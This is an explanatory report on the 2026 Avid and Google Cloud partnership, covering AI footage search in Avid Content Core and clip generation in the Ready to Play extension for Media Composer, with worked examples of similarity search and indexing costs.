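# The Avid and Google Cloud partnership on AI tools for film and television editing

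## Avid, Google Cloud and the agreement of April 2026

On 16 April 2026, Avid and Google Cloud announced a multi-year partnership to put generative and agentic AI into film and television editing. Avid is an American company that makes the editing system Media Composer and the audio system Pro Tools. Google Cloud is the part of Google that sells computing and AI services to businesses. Generative AI models produce new text, images, sound or video from a prompt. In agentic AI, a model plans and carries out several steps, using tools, to reach a person's stated goal. The companies expanded the partnership in September 2026, and in November Avid released the partnership's first AI extension for Media Composer.

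Most public information about these products comes from Avid and Google Cloud's own press releases, interviews and trade show demonstrations. Customers can already use some of the tools the companies have announced, but others have only been previewed.

### How footage becomes a finished cut

Post-production is the work on a film or programme after shooting, including editing, sound and visual effects. Editors work in a nonlinear editing system, software that lets them arrange pieces of footage in any order without altering the original files. Media Composer users call a piece of footage a clip, a folder of clips a bin, and the edit they build from clips a sequence. The sequence runs from left to right along a timeline.

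The work starts with ingest, which means copying each day's footage (the "dailies" or "rushes") into the editing project and backing it up during the shoot. The *2nd assistant editor skills checklist* from ScreenSkills, the British training body for the screen industries, lists this as the second assistant editor's job, along with checking every clip against the continuity notes to make sure that nothing is missing or wrongly labelled. The script supervisor writes these notes, recording what happened in each take and which one the director liked.

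Next, an assistant lines up the picture and sound, which the camera and sound recorder usually save as separate files, and checks that they stay in step. If several cameras filmed the same action, the assistant may group their clips so that the editor can switch between angles. According to ScreenSkills, if a clip has lost its sound or has the wrong scene number, someone also has to check the camera, sound and laboratory reports to find out why.

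Logging means writing metadata, the descriptive data that accompanies the footage. Some metadata comes from the set, such as timecodes, scene and take numbers, and the script supervisor's notes. This is especially useful on a scripted film, where the editors already know from the script roughly what a clip contains. Documentaries have no such script, so somebody has to watch the footage and describe it. Avid's *What's New* (2026), a product article from November, identifies documentary, unscripted, sports and archive work as the areas where useful moments are lost in hours of unlogged footage.

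The editor then chooses among the takes and joins the choices into a first assembly, also known as the rough cut or editor's cut. According to the careers site My First Job in Film, this begins once the rushes are in sync and the continuity notes are in each clip's metadata, and the editor often does it while the crew is still shooting. The editor puts the scenes in roughly the order of the story. The sound is patchy at this stage, and a title card may stand in for an effects shot that has not been made yet.

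The director and editor spend the rest of the schedule refining the cut. They trim shots, swap performances, move or drop scenes, and add B-roll, which is supplementary footage placed around the main action or an interview. They stop at picture lock, when everyone has approved the cut and the composers and sound mixers can work to timings that should no longer change.

Assistants do most of the work that comes before selection. ScreenSkills' *1st assistant editor skills checklist* includes setting up the project, bins, storage and backups, and its *Second assistant editor skills* places the second assistant under the first assistant's direction. The editor makes the creative choices. *Film & Video Editors*, a US occupational profile from My Next Move, describes the editor's job as to "select and combine the most effective shots of each scene". The division between the two jobs varies by production,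 however. ScreenSkills notes that, depending on the project's size and scope, an assistant may also serve as archive researcher, assembly editor and sometimes additional editor. A tool that prepares footage therefore takes over clerical work on some productions and, on others, part of a job that already involved creative decisions.

### Avid and its place in Hollywood

Bill Warner, a former marketing manager at the computer maker Apollo, founded Avid in August 1987. In April 1988 the company showed a prototype, the Avid/1 Media Composer, at the National Association of Broadcasters convention, now called the NAB Show. The prototype ran on an Apple Macintosh II. Media Composer went on sale in 1989, and film and television editors widely adopted it in the 1990s.

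Avid's shares traded on Nasdaq until 7 November 2023, when an affiliate of the private equity firm Symphony Technology Group (STG) completed its purchase of the company. The cash deal was valued at about $1.4 billion, or $27.05 a share (STG, 2023). Jeff Rosica, then chief executive, argued that Avid would innovate faster as a private company. Wellford Dillard now holds the post. Private ownership limits what outsiders can learn about the Google agreement, since a listed company has to disclose contracts that are material to its shareholders.

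Avid cites the Oscars as evidence of its standing in Hollywood. After the 2026 ceremony, it announced in *Celebrating the greatest creators* (2026) that 87% of the winning productions had used its tools. That figure covers both editing and sound, so it would include a film edited on a rival system but mixed in Pro Tools. A Los Angeles Times story, which ran in the Miami Herald as *Hollywood editors get new AI tool*, overstated the figure somewhat by saying that Avid's software was used to *edit* 87% of the winners. A better figure for Media Composer, from the same press release, is that four of the five nominees for Best Film Editing cut their films on it, including the winner, Andy Jurgensen, for *One Battle After Another*.

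That is close to Avid's counts from earlier years. Avid (2022) reported that all the Film Editing nominees had used Media Composer. After the 2024 awards, Avid counted four, and said that nine of the ten Best Picture nominees had been cut on the system, in a release that Sports Video Group ran as *Avid Celebrates Achievements of Its Creative Users at 96th Academy Awards* (2024). For 2026, Avid counted eight of the ten Best Picture nominees, but included films that had used any Avid product. The number cut on Media Composer therefore fell by at least one film between 2024 and 2026, which is too little to call a trend.

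Rivals keep similar lists. Adobe (2026), which makes the editing system Premiere, claimed two of the 2026 Best Picture contenders, *Marty Supreme* and *Train Dreams*, as films made with its tools. Parker Laramie edited *Train Dreams* in Premiere. Adobe's list also includes films that used its effects or review software, so one film can appear in both Adobe's and Avid's publicity. The Oscar figures are good evidence that most editors of prestige features still work in Media Composer, but they cover at most a few dozen films a year and leave out television, advertising and online video.

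### The AI that Avid already had

Media Composer had AI features well before the Google agreement, and the main ones dealt with speech. PhraseFind, a tool for searching dialogue, used to match the sound of a phrase against the recording. On 31 August 2023, Avid released previews of PhraseFind's successor, PhraseFind AI, and of ScriptSync AI (Avid, 2023). PhraseFind AI transcribes the dialogue so that an editor can search the text, see the whole sentence around a word and start cutting from the results. At launch it could detect 21 languages. ScriptSync AI lines up footage with the words of a script, so an editor can go from a line to the takes in which an actor speaks it. It can also help build a script from the clips.

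In July 2024, Avid added a Transcript Tool to PhraseFind as part of Media Composer 2024.6 (Avid, 2024). The tool displays a transcript of everything said in a clip, and editors can drag a passage of text into the sequence to add the matching footage. Avid's article about the release quoted the editor Benjamin Hershleder, who expected the tool to speed up the first assembly (Avid, 2024). By 2026, Avid listed PhraseFind and ScriptSync in its Ultimate subscription, at $539.99 a year, but not in the cheaper Standard one.

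The evidence that these tools save time comes from editors' statements relayed by Avid. Doc Crotzer, an editor, said in the 2023 release that ScriptSync AI would have saved "literally days" on a project his team had just finished without it, so his claim is an estimate. Jurgensen's account is stronger evidence because he had used the feature while cutting *One Battle After Another*. He searched the automatic transcripts for a word or phrase across all the takes and said that this saved him "so much time". Neither editor gave a measurement of the time saved.

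Transcripts don't help editors find shots in which nobody speaks. To find a shot of a woman closing a car door at dusk, an editor still needed a typed label or a good memory of the dailies.

### The announcement of 16 April

Avid (2026) and Google Cloud (2026) published the same text on their own sites. It covers two products, Media Composer and Avid Content Core. Content Core is a cloud platform that indexes media and production data across a company's storage, and it went on general sale that week.

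The April text refers throughout to Gemini, Google's family of general models that can analyse text, images, sound and video, and to Vertex AI, the Google Cloud product through which businesses use such models. In connection with Content Core, it also mentions BigQuery, which analyses very large sets of data; Vision Warehouse, which stores and searches images and video; and Vertex AI Search, which handles queries. By September the companies were referring to Gemini Enterprise instead of Vertex AI. The April text does not mention Veo, Google's video generation model, although the extension that Avid released in November uses it.

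Much of what the companies promised applies to the early stages of editing. Content Core was to offer semantic search, which finds footage from a description even when no label contains the same words. A Gemini extension for Media Composer was to enrich metadata and automate logging. It was also to generate B-roll, a different kind of task because it creates images that no camera shot. The companies also described digital assistants that could match visual styles and identify emotional cues in raw footage, both of which editors do when judging takes.

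Anil Jain, who runs the strategic industries business at Google Cloud, went further in his statement for the release, describing an agent that would do the laborious work of "matching styles and filling timelines", which includes assembly. Avid's staff were more cautious that month. Craig Wilson, a senior director of product management, insisted in NewscastStudio's *Avid makes the case that the most valuable AI in a newsroom* (2026) that the user still makes "the ultimate choice of what shot goes in the timeline". Danny Hollingsworth, who markets Avid's post-production products, said in TechRadar's *'Stay focused on storytelling'* that editors need not use the tools at all and that creative decisions stay with them. Jain and Wilson could both be right if an agent proposes shots and an editor accepts or rejects them, but the April release does not describe how that would work.

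In an interview with the Los Angeles Times on the day of the announcement, Dillard said that "the primary bottleneck in Hollywood is manual labor", referring to editing and the management of thousands of hours of footage. He described the frustration of clicking in and out of Media Composer to find one shot, when an editor could describe the shot and have the software search for it. He also said that demand for content is "almost insatiable" but money is limited, so shorter schedules would let studios make more within their present budgets and help smaller production houses compete.

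The first part of this is believable to anyone who has followed a day's rushes through ingest, syncing and logging. The second part also assumes that editing labour limits how many films and programmes are made. Shooting and visual effects cost money too, and a studio may commission fewer programmes for reasons unrelated to editing. Dillard gave no figures in the interview to show that editing is the main constraint.

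The saved time could also go to either editors or studios. Hollingsworth told TechRadar that editors want more time to think and experiment, and that the partnership provides it. Dillard hoped for more content on the same budgets. If a studio uses the saved hours to make an extra programme, editors can't use them to try other versions of a scene. In television news, where companies are merging and staffs are shrinking, Wilson told NewscastStudio that the journalists who remain "are going to be expected to deliver more".

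The Miami Herald story also cited a sceptic, Ramesh Srinivasan, a professor of information studies at the University of California, Los Angeles. He doubted that studios would use this kind of AI only for mechanical tasks, since editing depends on a sense of storytelling. He also said that early research shows AI-made content flattening creativity, but the article does not identify the research. Jain's comments to the same reporter lend some support to his doubt about mechanical tasks. Jain said the tools could alter a scene's background or help make promotional material. Jain suggested that cutting a promo is dull work, but it still involves choosing shots.

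The announcement does not include Pro Tools, which Avid says every nominee for Best Sound in 2026 used. The companies called the new features a foundation for later work across Avid's portfolio, which could include Pro Tools. Avid's home page, *Professional Audio, Video & Media Production*, advertises an AI stem separator in the 2026.11 release of Pro Tools, which splits a mixed recording into its component parts. The tool runs locally, and Avid's short description does not mention Google.

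### What the companies did not disclose

In their April announcement, the companies wrote that Media Composer "now features" a Gemini extension. Streaming Media's *NAB 2026* reports that at the NAB Show a few days later, Avid and Google showed what they called a tech preview, with no release date. Hollingsworth also spoke of previews. The first extension to reach editors, Ready to Play, arrived on 10 November, almost seven months after the announcement. Content Core was on sale in April.

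The announcement does not include a price for either product. Avid and Google were still working on the price of the generative features in April, according to Streaming Media. In November, Andy Stout reported in *Avid Ready to Play* that Avid charges nothing extra for the extension to customers with the Ultimate and Enterprise versions of Media Composer, but they need a Google Cloud billing account and pay Google for what they use. The cost to a production therefore depends on how much footage its editors generate or analyse, and cannot be found in Avid's price list. Neither company has said in its announcements how much, if anything, one pays the other.

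The only stated length of the agreement is "multi-year", and Avid (2026) again gave no end date when it announced the expansion on 11 September. The end date would presumably matter to a studio deciding whether to index decades of archive footage with Google's models.

The companies also did not say whether the deal is exclusive. Later remarks suggest that it is not, or not entirely, on Avid's side. Wilson told NewscastStudio that Content Core runs on Amazon's cloud and uses Google for search because Avid wants to be "cloud agnostic to an extent". He also said that partner companies make about 60 extensions for Media Composer. Hollingsworth named several that use AI, including Quickture, which turns hours of raw footage into a structured narrative. It is still unknown whether Avid may offer another company's video generator on the same terms as Google's, or whether Google may sell the same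 integration to Adobe.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns the time saved. In April the companies promised to turn "weeks of manual archive discovery into seconds", but Google Cloud's *Avid case study* describes the same improvement as hours to seconds. The starting figure was probably never measured, since it differs between the two documents. Neither document includes a test on a known archive with a set of requests, so readers cannot check the claim, and neither counts the time an editor spends looking through the results for the right shot. The September release adds a survey of Avid's customers, but it covers their opinions of AI in general and includes no timings for these products. The customer in Google's case study is Avid itself, and Google names no studio that has searched its archive this way.

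## Searching footage in plain language with Avid Content Core

Avid Content Core is the part of the partnership for finding footage. Users open it in a web browser, search the media at all of their company's connected sites at once, and play the results as proxies (smaller, lower-resolution copies of the original files). Avid's manual also lists tools for assembling a sequence and publishing it on different platforms.

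### From trade show preview to product

Avid's interest in semantic search goes back at least to February 2022, when Gonsalves (2022), one of its engineering fellows, gave a talk titled *AI-Based Video Codecs and Semantic Video Search*. Gonsalves argued that production teams had to make more high-quality content with fewer resources, and Dillard made a similar argument four years later.

Avid (2025) announced Content Core on 10 September 2025, just before IBC, the broadcasting industry's trade show in Amsterdam. It described the platform as a single layer for the identity, storage, metadata and rights of every piece of media. Each piece would get a unique fingerprint so staff could trace its origin, track its use and measure the return on it. When Avid (2025) took the platform to New York a month later, it said only that customers would "eventually" be able to measure the return.

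Content Core was not on sale at that point. TVBEurope reported that Avid was using IBC to show what would come "at launch in 2026". Avid had also built a proof of concept that assembled a Media Composer sequence from a simple search. On 2 April 2026, two weeks before the Google deal, Avid announced in *Winning in the new media economy* (2026) that the platform was on sale.

Avid announced the next upgrade in September 2026, in its own release on the 8th (Avid, 2026) and the joint release with Google on the 11th. The additions include asset management that works across a customer's own storage without moving the whole library into one place, and Avid Assist, a framework for building agents that carry out production steps within a company's permissions. Avid scheduled the first demonstrations for IBC that week. It called Content Core itself "fully available", but wrote about the asset management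 in the future tense and described the Assist demonstrations as early.

The September upgrade also introduced Content Core Insights, which answers managers' questions about the business and has little to do with finding shots. The first version combines production data with the customer's own accounting and staffing records. Managers can use it to forecast the staff and equipment they will need, spot idle resources, and assign costs to programmes more accurately. In the joint release, Avid and Google said that executives could also ask about "content performance" in plain language. Three days earlier, Avid had said it would link costs to a programme's earnings "over time". Insights was therefore mainly a tool for costs when Avid first showed it. Avid has published no example of a forecast that customers could check against actual results.

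### Which Google services do the work

Vision Warehouse is the Google service, among those the companies named in April, that makes footage searchable. According to *Using the Search Settings App*, a page of Avid's product manual as it stood in May 2026, Avid's search engine sends proxies to Vision Warehouse for analysis and later passes it each user's query. Vision Warehouse returns matches, which Avid's software processes and displays. The page does not mention Vertex AI Search, which the April announcement also credits, so that service's role is unclear. The companies presented BigQuery as part of the searchable archive in April, then tied it to Insights in September.

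The companies' switch from Vertex AI to Gemini Enterprise was partly a name change. In *Introducing Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, powering the next wave of agents*, Gerstenhaber and Bachman (2026) announced on 22 April that Google would from then on deliver all Vertex AI services through the new platform. However, the companies also said in September that Gemini Enterprise now writes descriptions of footage as customers import it, a function that Avid does not list in the May manual.

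### How footage becomes searchable

Before anyone can search by picture, the customer needs proxies in the cloud. According to Avid's *System Requirements and Overview*, workstations at the customer's site make these copies from the high-resolution originals, and the copies are then uploaded to Content Core.

The software next selects which frames to analyse. A film runs at 24 frames a second and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so most systems take a sample, often one frame a second. Avid has not published the rate that Content Core uses.

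Avid says Vision Warehouse transcribes the audio and uses optical character recognition to read any words on screen, such as a street sign or the scrolling banner on a news channel. According to Avid's *Using the Transcript Tab*, users can filter a transcript by speaker and click on a word to jump to that moment in the clip. In May the feature covered only master clips, the original pieces of footage in a project, from two of Avid's production systems.

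Twelve Labs, a company that sells video search, notes that Avid's older MediaCentral systems could already use cloud services to automatically tag footage, transcribe speech and read on-screen text. Those systems then searched the resulting labels, so someone who typed "boat" could miss a shot of a sailing boat tagged "yacht".

Detection software can mark the objects and faces in each sampled frame, and a model like Gemini can write a sentence about what happens, such as "a woman in a red coat shuts the door of a taxi". Hollingsworth told TechRadar that Google Cloud supplies object and people detection for Content Core. Avid and Google announced the written descriptions in September. The companies have not published the model's instructions or said how much footage each description covers.

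An embedding model then turns each piece of footage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Training teaches the model to give similar vectors to things with similar meanings. Google Cloud's *Image Warehouse overview* explains that, for still images, one model converts both the pictures and the text of a query into vectors, so the software can compare a sentence with a photograph directly. Avid confirms that Content Core uses embeddings for semantic search. For video, developers load the vectors into an index, and a search returns the relevant stretches of footage, according to Google Cloud's *Batch Video Warehouse Overview*.

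When an editor types a request, the software turns that into a vector as well and ranks the footage by how close it is. Avid confirms only that the most relevant results come first. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ × ‖c‖)

Here q is the query's vector and c is the clip's. The top half of the fraction is the sum of each number in q times the number in the same position in c. The bottom half is the product of the two vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

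Suppose an editor searches for "a car door closing at dusk" and each vector has only three numbers, one each for cars, people and evening light. The query's vector is (2, 1, 2), which has a length of 3.

| Clip | Vector | Length | q · c | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman shuts a taxi door as the street lamps come on | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| A couple walks along a beach at sunset | (0, 3, 4) | 5 | 0 + 3 + 8 = 11 | 11/15 = 0.73 |
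| An empty car stands in the midday sun | (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 6 + 0 + 0 = 6 | 6/9 = 0.67 |

The taxi comes first even if nobody has labelled it. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which have a meaning that a person could name. Comparing a query with every vector in a huge archive would be slow, so large systems use approximate methods that check only the most promising part of the index. According to a guide hosted by Mintlify, Google's Vector Search finds the nearest matches among billions of vectors in milliseconds. Avid has not said whether Content Core uses that service.

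According to Avid's product page, Content Core also ranks results by how often people use an asset, what the production is working on, and the user's role. This could help a journalist on a breaking story, whose colleagues are all pulling the same material. It might hinder a documentary researcher, because footage that nobody has opened for thirty years has no recent activity to raise its ranking.

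### Missed and false matches

The beach clip in the example contains no car and no door, yet it scores 0.73. If the archive had no shot of the taxi, the beach would come first. A similarity search ranks whatever clips the archive contains, so an editor can't tell from the order alone whether a good match exists. A system can hide results below a minimum score, but a high minimum also hides useful shots that score low.

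Avid treats some loose matching as a benefit. Avid's *Using the Simple Search* gives the example of a search for "beach", which may bring up a sand castle, a sailing boat or a sunset over the ocean to help users develop a story. Any of these would suit an editor who needs a summery cutaway, but an editor looking for one particular beach would have to add detail. Avid suggests queries like "woman on beach with white hat". Users can also speak a request or supply a picture to find similar footage.

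Content Core's simple search ignores quotation marks and wildcards, so users can't use it to limit results to an exact phrase. The search box within a clip's transcript accepts only one word at a time. Editors looking for a specific line of dialogue are probably still better off with PhraseFind AI or ScriptSync AI inside Media Composer.

Sampling causes a different kind of miss. At one frame a second, software looks at one frame in 24, so an event that lasts half a second has only an even chance of being sampled. A glance between two actors can be shorter than that. Google has started to address this in Gemini with a new "agentic" mode, which PPC Land reported can go back over selected parts of a video at a higher frame rate. Google recommends it for split-second changes and for finding single moments in hours of footage. The mode may come to Content Core, but Avid has not announced that.

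Language may also matter, since Google Cloud lists six languages for semantic search of stored video in Vision Warehouse: English, Spanish, Portuguese, French, Japanese and Chinese. A broadcaster that works in Arabic or German would want to test the search in its own language before paying to index an archive. The Gemini descriptions added in September could help with footage in other languages, because a model can describe a picture in English whatever language the people in it are speaking.

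Emotional cues are harder to search for than any of this. In April, Avid and Google said that users could search by emotion as well as by action and dialogue, but they did not explain how the software identifies emotion. A model can recognise tears, a raised voice or a smile, but whether the tears show grief or relief depends on the story, which may not be in the clip. Scripted scenes are more difficult still, because an actor can cry at the same line in ten takes, and the editor chooses between them on differences that a general description such as "a woman crying" would leave out. Emotional search therefore seems more useful for narrowing down 100 hours of documentary interviews than for finding the best performance of a scripted scene.

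Researchers usually test video retrieval with a collection of clips and a written caption for each. The system ranks the clips for each caption, and its score is the share of captions for which the right clip comes first, or in the first five or ten. VentureBeat reported that Gemini Embedding 2, a Google model that makes vectors directly from video and sound, outperformed leading rivals at matching text with video. In tests of long-video understanding, a model answers questions about a long recording. These tests show whether it can keep track of events, but not whether it can find one shot among thousands of files.

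An editor could learn only a little about Content Core from a good score on either kind of test, because Avid has not said which embedding model it uses. Captioned test clips also usually have one correct answer each, whereas a film's rushes contain dozens of near-identical takes. A useful trial would search an archive that people had already logged by hand and measure recall (the share of suitable shots that the search finds) and precision (the share of its results that are suitable). If an archive held 20 suitable shots and a search returned 50 clips including 15 of them, recall would be 75% and precision 30%. Avid has not published recall or precision figures for Content Core.

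### Facial recognition

Facial recognition could save archive researchers a lot of work by finding every appearance of a politician. Hollingsworth listed it among the Content Core features that Google Cloud powers, but Avid's documents are less clear about whether Content Core includes it. The May manual says that Vision Warehouse produces transcripts, on-screen text, embeddings "and more", without mentioning faces. On its AI products page, Avid lists "smart facial recognition" under MediaCentral, its older production system, and not among the Content Core features.

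He may have meant face detection, which finds faces in a frame, rather than recognition, which identifies whose faces they are. Recognition needs reference pictures. Microsoft's *Get face detection insights* explains how this works in a competing service. The software extracts features from enrolled images of a person, stores them as a template, and compares new faces with it. Good pictures that show natural variation, such as the person with and without glasses, make better templates. Such variation matters in an archive where the same person may appear at 30 and at 70.

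Large technology companies have become careful with face recognition. Google Cloud shut down the celebrity recognition feature of its Vision API, a separate image analysis service, on 16 September 2025. Microsoft offers a celebrity model that covers about one million faces, but its *Customize a Person model with the Azure AI Video Indexer website* says that customers have to apply for access and meet Microsoft's conditions. If Content Core does recognise faces, a broadcaster would need to know who supplies the reference pictures and who else can use the templates, and Avid has not published this information.

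Mistakes also add up quickly. Suppose faces appear 50,000 times in an archive, 20 of those appearances are of a particular politician, and the software wrongly identifies one in every 1,000 other faces as the politician. A search for the politician would return about 50 false matches along with the 20 real appearances. A researcher could weed out the false matches in a few minutes, but a newsroom that let the software write names into its metadata would have about 50 false labels in its archive.

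Searching for a name can also work without facial recognition. News footage often carries a caption with the speaker's name, which Content Core can read, and a presenter may say the name aloud. This would not work for a clip of a politician walking silently through a crowd, with no caption or spoken name.

### What it costs to index 100 hours

Sampling one frame a second from a documentary's 100 hours of footage gives 360,000 frames out of about 8.6 million. Google charges for Gemini by the token, the small unit into which a model breaks text, pictures and sound. According to Google's *Media resolution*, the Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models use 25 tokens for each second of audio and 70 for each video frame by default, or 280 per frame at high resolution. At the default setting, the 100 hours comes to 34.2 million tokens, with 25.2 million for pictures and 9 million for sound. At high resolution,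 the total is 109.8 million.

Prices depend on the model. Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $0.75 per million input tokens until the end of 2026 and $1.50 after that, while the larger Gemini 4 Argon has cost $4.00 since 1 December. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Vision pricing* lists Vision Warehouse at $3 per hour of machine time, with 0.292 machine hours for each hour of video. Google also charges $0.10 per minute for automatic object labelling after the first 1,000 minutes in a month, according to Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API pricing*.

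| Way to analyse 100 hours of footage | Calculation | List price, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default resolution | 34.2 million tokens × $0.75 | $25.65 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high resolution | 109.8 million tokens × $0.75 | $82.35 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, default resolution | 34.2 million tokens × $4.00 | $136.80 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high resolution | 109.8 million tokens × $4.00 | $439.20 |
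| Vision Warehouse | 29.2 machine hours × $3.00 | $87.60 |
| Labelling by the minute | 5,000 paid minutes × $0.10 | $500.00 |

The Gemini figures cover only the model's input. If the model wrote 100 tokens of description, roughly 75 words, for every ten seconds of footage, it would produce 3.6 million tokens. That would add $13.50 with Flash or $72 with Argon, and more if the model reasons at length first. However, PPC Land reported that the agentic mode cuts token use by up to 88%.

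These are Google's prices to developers. Content Core's customers buy from Avid, whose announcements give no price, so they may pay very different amounts. At Google's prices, the analysis itself is cheap. One person would need two and a half working weeks to watch 100 hours of footage at normal speed, and even the most expensive method in the table costs less than most productions would pay for that work.

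Over time, keeping a large archive searchable costs more than indexing it. In Google's example of 36,000 hours of video, building the index costs $31,536 once, and the machines that keep it ready cost $12,960 every 30 days. In less than three months, the customer has spent more on the machines than on building the index. Each search adds only a third of a cent.

### From weeks to seconds

Avid and Google claim that search turns weeks of archive work into seconds, but they are comparing the whole of the old job with one step of the new one, the query. That step could plausibly take seconds, because comparing a sentence with millions of vectors is quick once the index exists, and Hollingsworth also spoke of results "in seconds". The old job could take weeks in some cases, such as when a researcher has to watch 100 hours of unlogged tape.

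Much of the waiting now happens before the first search. Content Core makes proxies automatically for new material, but an old archive also needs proxies before anyone can search its pictures. Footage on tape or film would have to be digitised first. If the proxies run at 2 megabits a second and the company can upload at 100 megabits a second, 100 hours of footage would take two hours to upload, and an archive of 36,000 hours would take 30 days. Google can analyse up to 100 videos at once, so the analysis would probably take less time than the upload. Google Cloud's published quota limits each Vision Warehouse project to 36,000 hours of video per region, which a channel that broadcasts around the clock would fill in just over four years.

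In the spring of 2026, some archives could not connect to Content Core at all. Avid stated in its system requirements that Asset Management, a MediaCentral module for cataloguing and searching media, was "not integrated with Avid Content Core in this release". That release was available around the time of the "weeks to seconds" announcement. The asset management features Avid announced in September may fill this gap once customers have them.

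Somebody still has to watch the search results. Looking at 50 clips for 20 seconds each takes about 17 minutes, and an editor who doesn't find the right shot will rephrase the request and start again. Then the production has to check that it has the right to use the footage. Content Core can filter results by rights information, but only if someone has recorded it. A fairer claim would be that searching footage a company has already indexed may take minutes or hours instead of days or weeks of viewing. That would still be a large saving, particularly for a broadcaster that uses the same archive every day and spreads the cost of indexing over thousands of searches.

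Named customers have so far said what they expect from Content Core but have not reported measurements. In November 2025, five months before the product went on sale, Avid (2025) quoted Talal Awamleh, chief executive of the Middle Eastern post-production company Arab Telemedia Group, as saying "I think it will help producers reduce the time they need" to find stock shots and images. Hejar Berenji, chief technical officer of the Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw, spoke of its "potential" for creating and managing content. Neither described a search that his staff had carried out. Both companies would also be good tests of language support, because Google's list of languages for Vision Warehouse does not include Arabic or Kurdish.

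## Creating, changing and describing clips with Ready to Play

On 10 November 2026, Avid released Ready to Play, a Media Composer extension that uses Google's models to make a new clip, change an existing one or describe what a clip contains. Content Core, by contrast, can only find footage that already exists.

### From preview to product

Avid and Google were still showing the Gemini extension for Media Composer as a preview when they wrote on 16 April that the software "now features" it. Two weeks earlier, Avid had listed AI logging, metadata and clip generation among its "technology previews" for the NAB Show. At the show, Hollingsworth told ProVideo Coalition that the extension was "able to do some stuff" and would evolve before its release.

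Streaming Media's reporter saw a demonstration in which typed instructions made a young woman in a room cry, greet another person, put her sunglasses on her head and leave. The reporter found her movements natural and the background very realistic. But the companies had prepared the demonstration, and editors could not yet try the tool on their own footage.

On 27 August, Avid (2026) promised to show a "new Google Gemini panel" at IBC. The joint release of 11 September listed what editors could do with the panel, again in the present tense. Avid's launch article in November doesn't mention the panel, but Ready to Play performs some of the same tasks and seems to be the first part of the panel to reach customers.

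| Function | When Avid or Google described it | In Ready to Play at launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Generating B-roll | April and September | Yes, as Create Video |
| Tagging and logging footage | April and September | Partly, as descriptions from Analyze Video |
| Extending a shot | April | Not listed |
| Transcribing more languages | April | Not listed |
| Matching styles and filling timelines | April | Not listed |
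| Finding stock footage | September | Not listed |
| Translation | September | Not listed |

According to Google Cloud, Veo can already extend an existing video, which is one of the missing functions, so Avid may only need to connect it to Media Composer. Finding stock footage, however, requires a library of real shots and a licence to use them. Avid suggests using Create Video for "stock-style coverage", but a generated view of Lisbon may show streets that don't exist.

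Modify Video changes existing footage. Neither joint announcement had listed this among the editing functions. Avid plans to add functions to Ready to Play in future releases but has not named them or given dates.

The product names are easy to confuse. *Avid's Ready to Edit Brings AI to Media Composer* (Kurz, 2026) describes Ready to Play, although its headline names Ready to Edit, a separate tool for preparing footage that Avid had not yet released.

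### Making a clip with Create Video

An editor using Create Video types a description of a shot or supplies a still image. Creamer (2026) reports in *Avid Ready to Play AI for Media Composer* that editors can take the still from a clip or sequence in their project. The extension sends the request to Google and puts the result in a bin as a new clip. The editor then decides whether to cut the clip into the sequence.

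The extension uses Gemini and Veo. Avid doesn't say which model performs each function, but Veo presumably makes the clips, since it is Google's video generator. The interface shows which model is in use, and editors can choose among the models Avid supports.

Google describes Veo 3 as a latent diffusion model. "Latent" means that the model works on a compressed version of the video, in which far fewer numbers represent the picture. "Diffusion" refers to the training method. Engineers take a compressed clip, mix random noise into it, and train the model to predict the noise they added. For each number in the clip, the mixture is:

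noisy value = a × original value + b × noise

The weights a and b set how much noise goes in. Suppose the original value is 0.8, the noise is −0.5, a is 0.6 and b is 0.8. The noisy value is then 0.48 − 0.40 = 0.08. If the model correctly predicts noise of −0.5, reversing the sum recovers the original value, (0.08 + 0.40) / 0.6 = 0.8. If it predicts −0.4, the result is (0.08 + 0.32) / 0.6 = 0.67 instead. Training adjusts the model over a huge number of examples to make these errors smaller.

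To make a new clip, the software starts with only noise. The model predicts the noise and the software removes some of it, and they repeat this many times until they have a compressed video. Another part of the system turns the editor's prompt into vectors, much as a search engine does with a query, and these guide each prediction towards a video that fits the prompt. The model works on all the frames together, which helps keep details such as the colour of a coat the same throughout. Finally, a decoder expands the compressed video into full frames.

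A still image gives the model much more visual information than a sentence does. The model can use the image as the first frame and generate frames that plausibly follow. It still has to make up anything outside the picture, such as what appears when the camera pans left. Google Cloud says Veo can also take a chosen last frame, which could help an editor bridge two existing shots, but Avid does not list that option in Ready to Play.

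Because the software starts from different random noise each time, the same prompt can give an editor a good shot on one attempt and a poor one on the next. The images it generates are meant to look plausible and may not be accurate. For example, a generated hospital will look realistic but won't match the one where the crew is filming.

### A missing establishing shot

An establishing shot shows viewers where a scene takes place, usually from outside and at a distance. Suppose a television drama has a scene in a small hospital above a fishing harbour. The crew has filmed the actors in the ward but won't film the exterior for another three weeks. Without the exterior shot, the sequence cuts straight from a kitchen to a hospital bed, and the director can't judge whether the change of place is clear.

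Editors have traditionally filled such a gap with a storyboard drawing or a written description on a black screen. With Create Video, the editor could type: "Wide shot of a small stone hospital above a harbour at dawn. Light rain. One ambulance is parked outside. The camera does not move." The prompt includes rain because the windows in the ward scene are wet.

If the editor started from the location scout's photograph, the result would probably match the real building better. The prompt should then focus on movement, such as rain falling and the ambulance's lights going out. Google gives similar advice to users of Google Vids, its video app for office workers, and warns that redundant description confuses the model.

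Suppose the fifth attempt is good enough. The editor cuts four seconds of it between the kitchen and the ward, adds the sound of gulls, and shows the sequence to the director. They may find that the shot needs to last six seconds, or that the scene works better without it, in which case the crew would be saved a trip to the harbour.

When the real footage arrives, the editor replaces the generated clip with it on the timeline. Hollingsworth told ProVideo Coalition that "you just plug it in", which holds if the real shot has the same framing and pace. If the camera operator found a better angle, with a slow reveal of the harbour, the editor will have to retime the opening of the scene.

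The cost of generating a clip depends on the model's price per second, the clip's length and the number of attempts. Google charged $0.40 per second for Veo 3.1 with sound when it released the model in October 2025, and $0.15 for the faster Veo 3.1 Fast. The table uses those launch prices for eight-second clips. Google has cut Veo's prices before, and the models that Ready to Play supports may cost more or less today.

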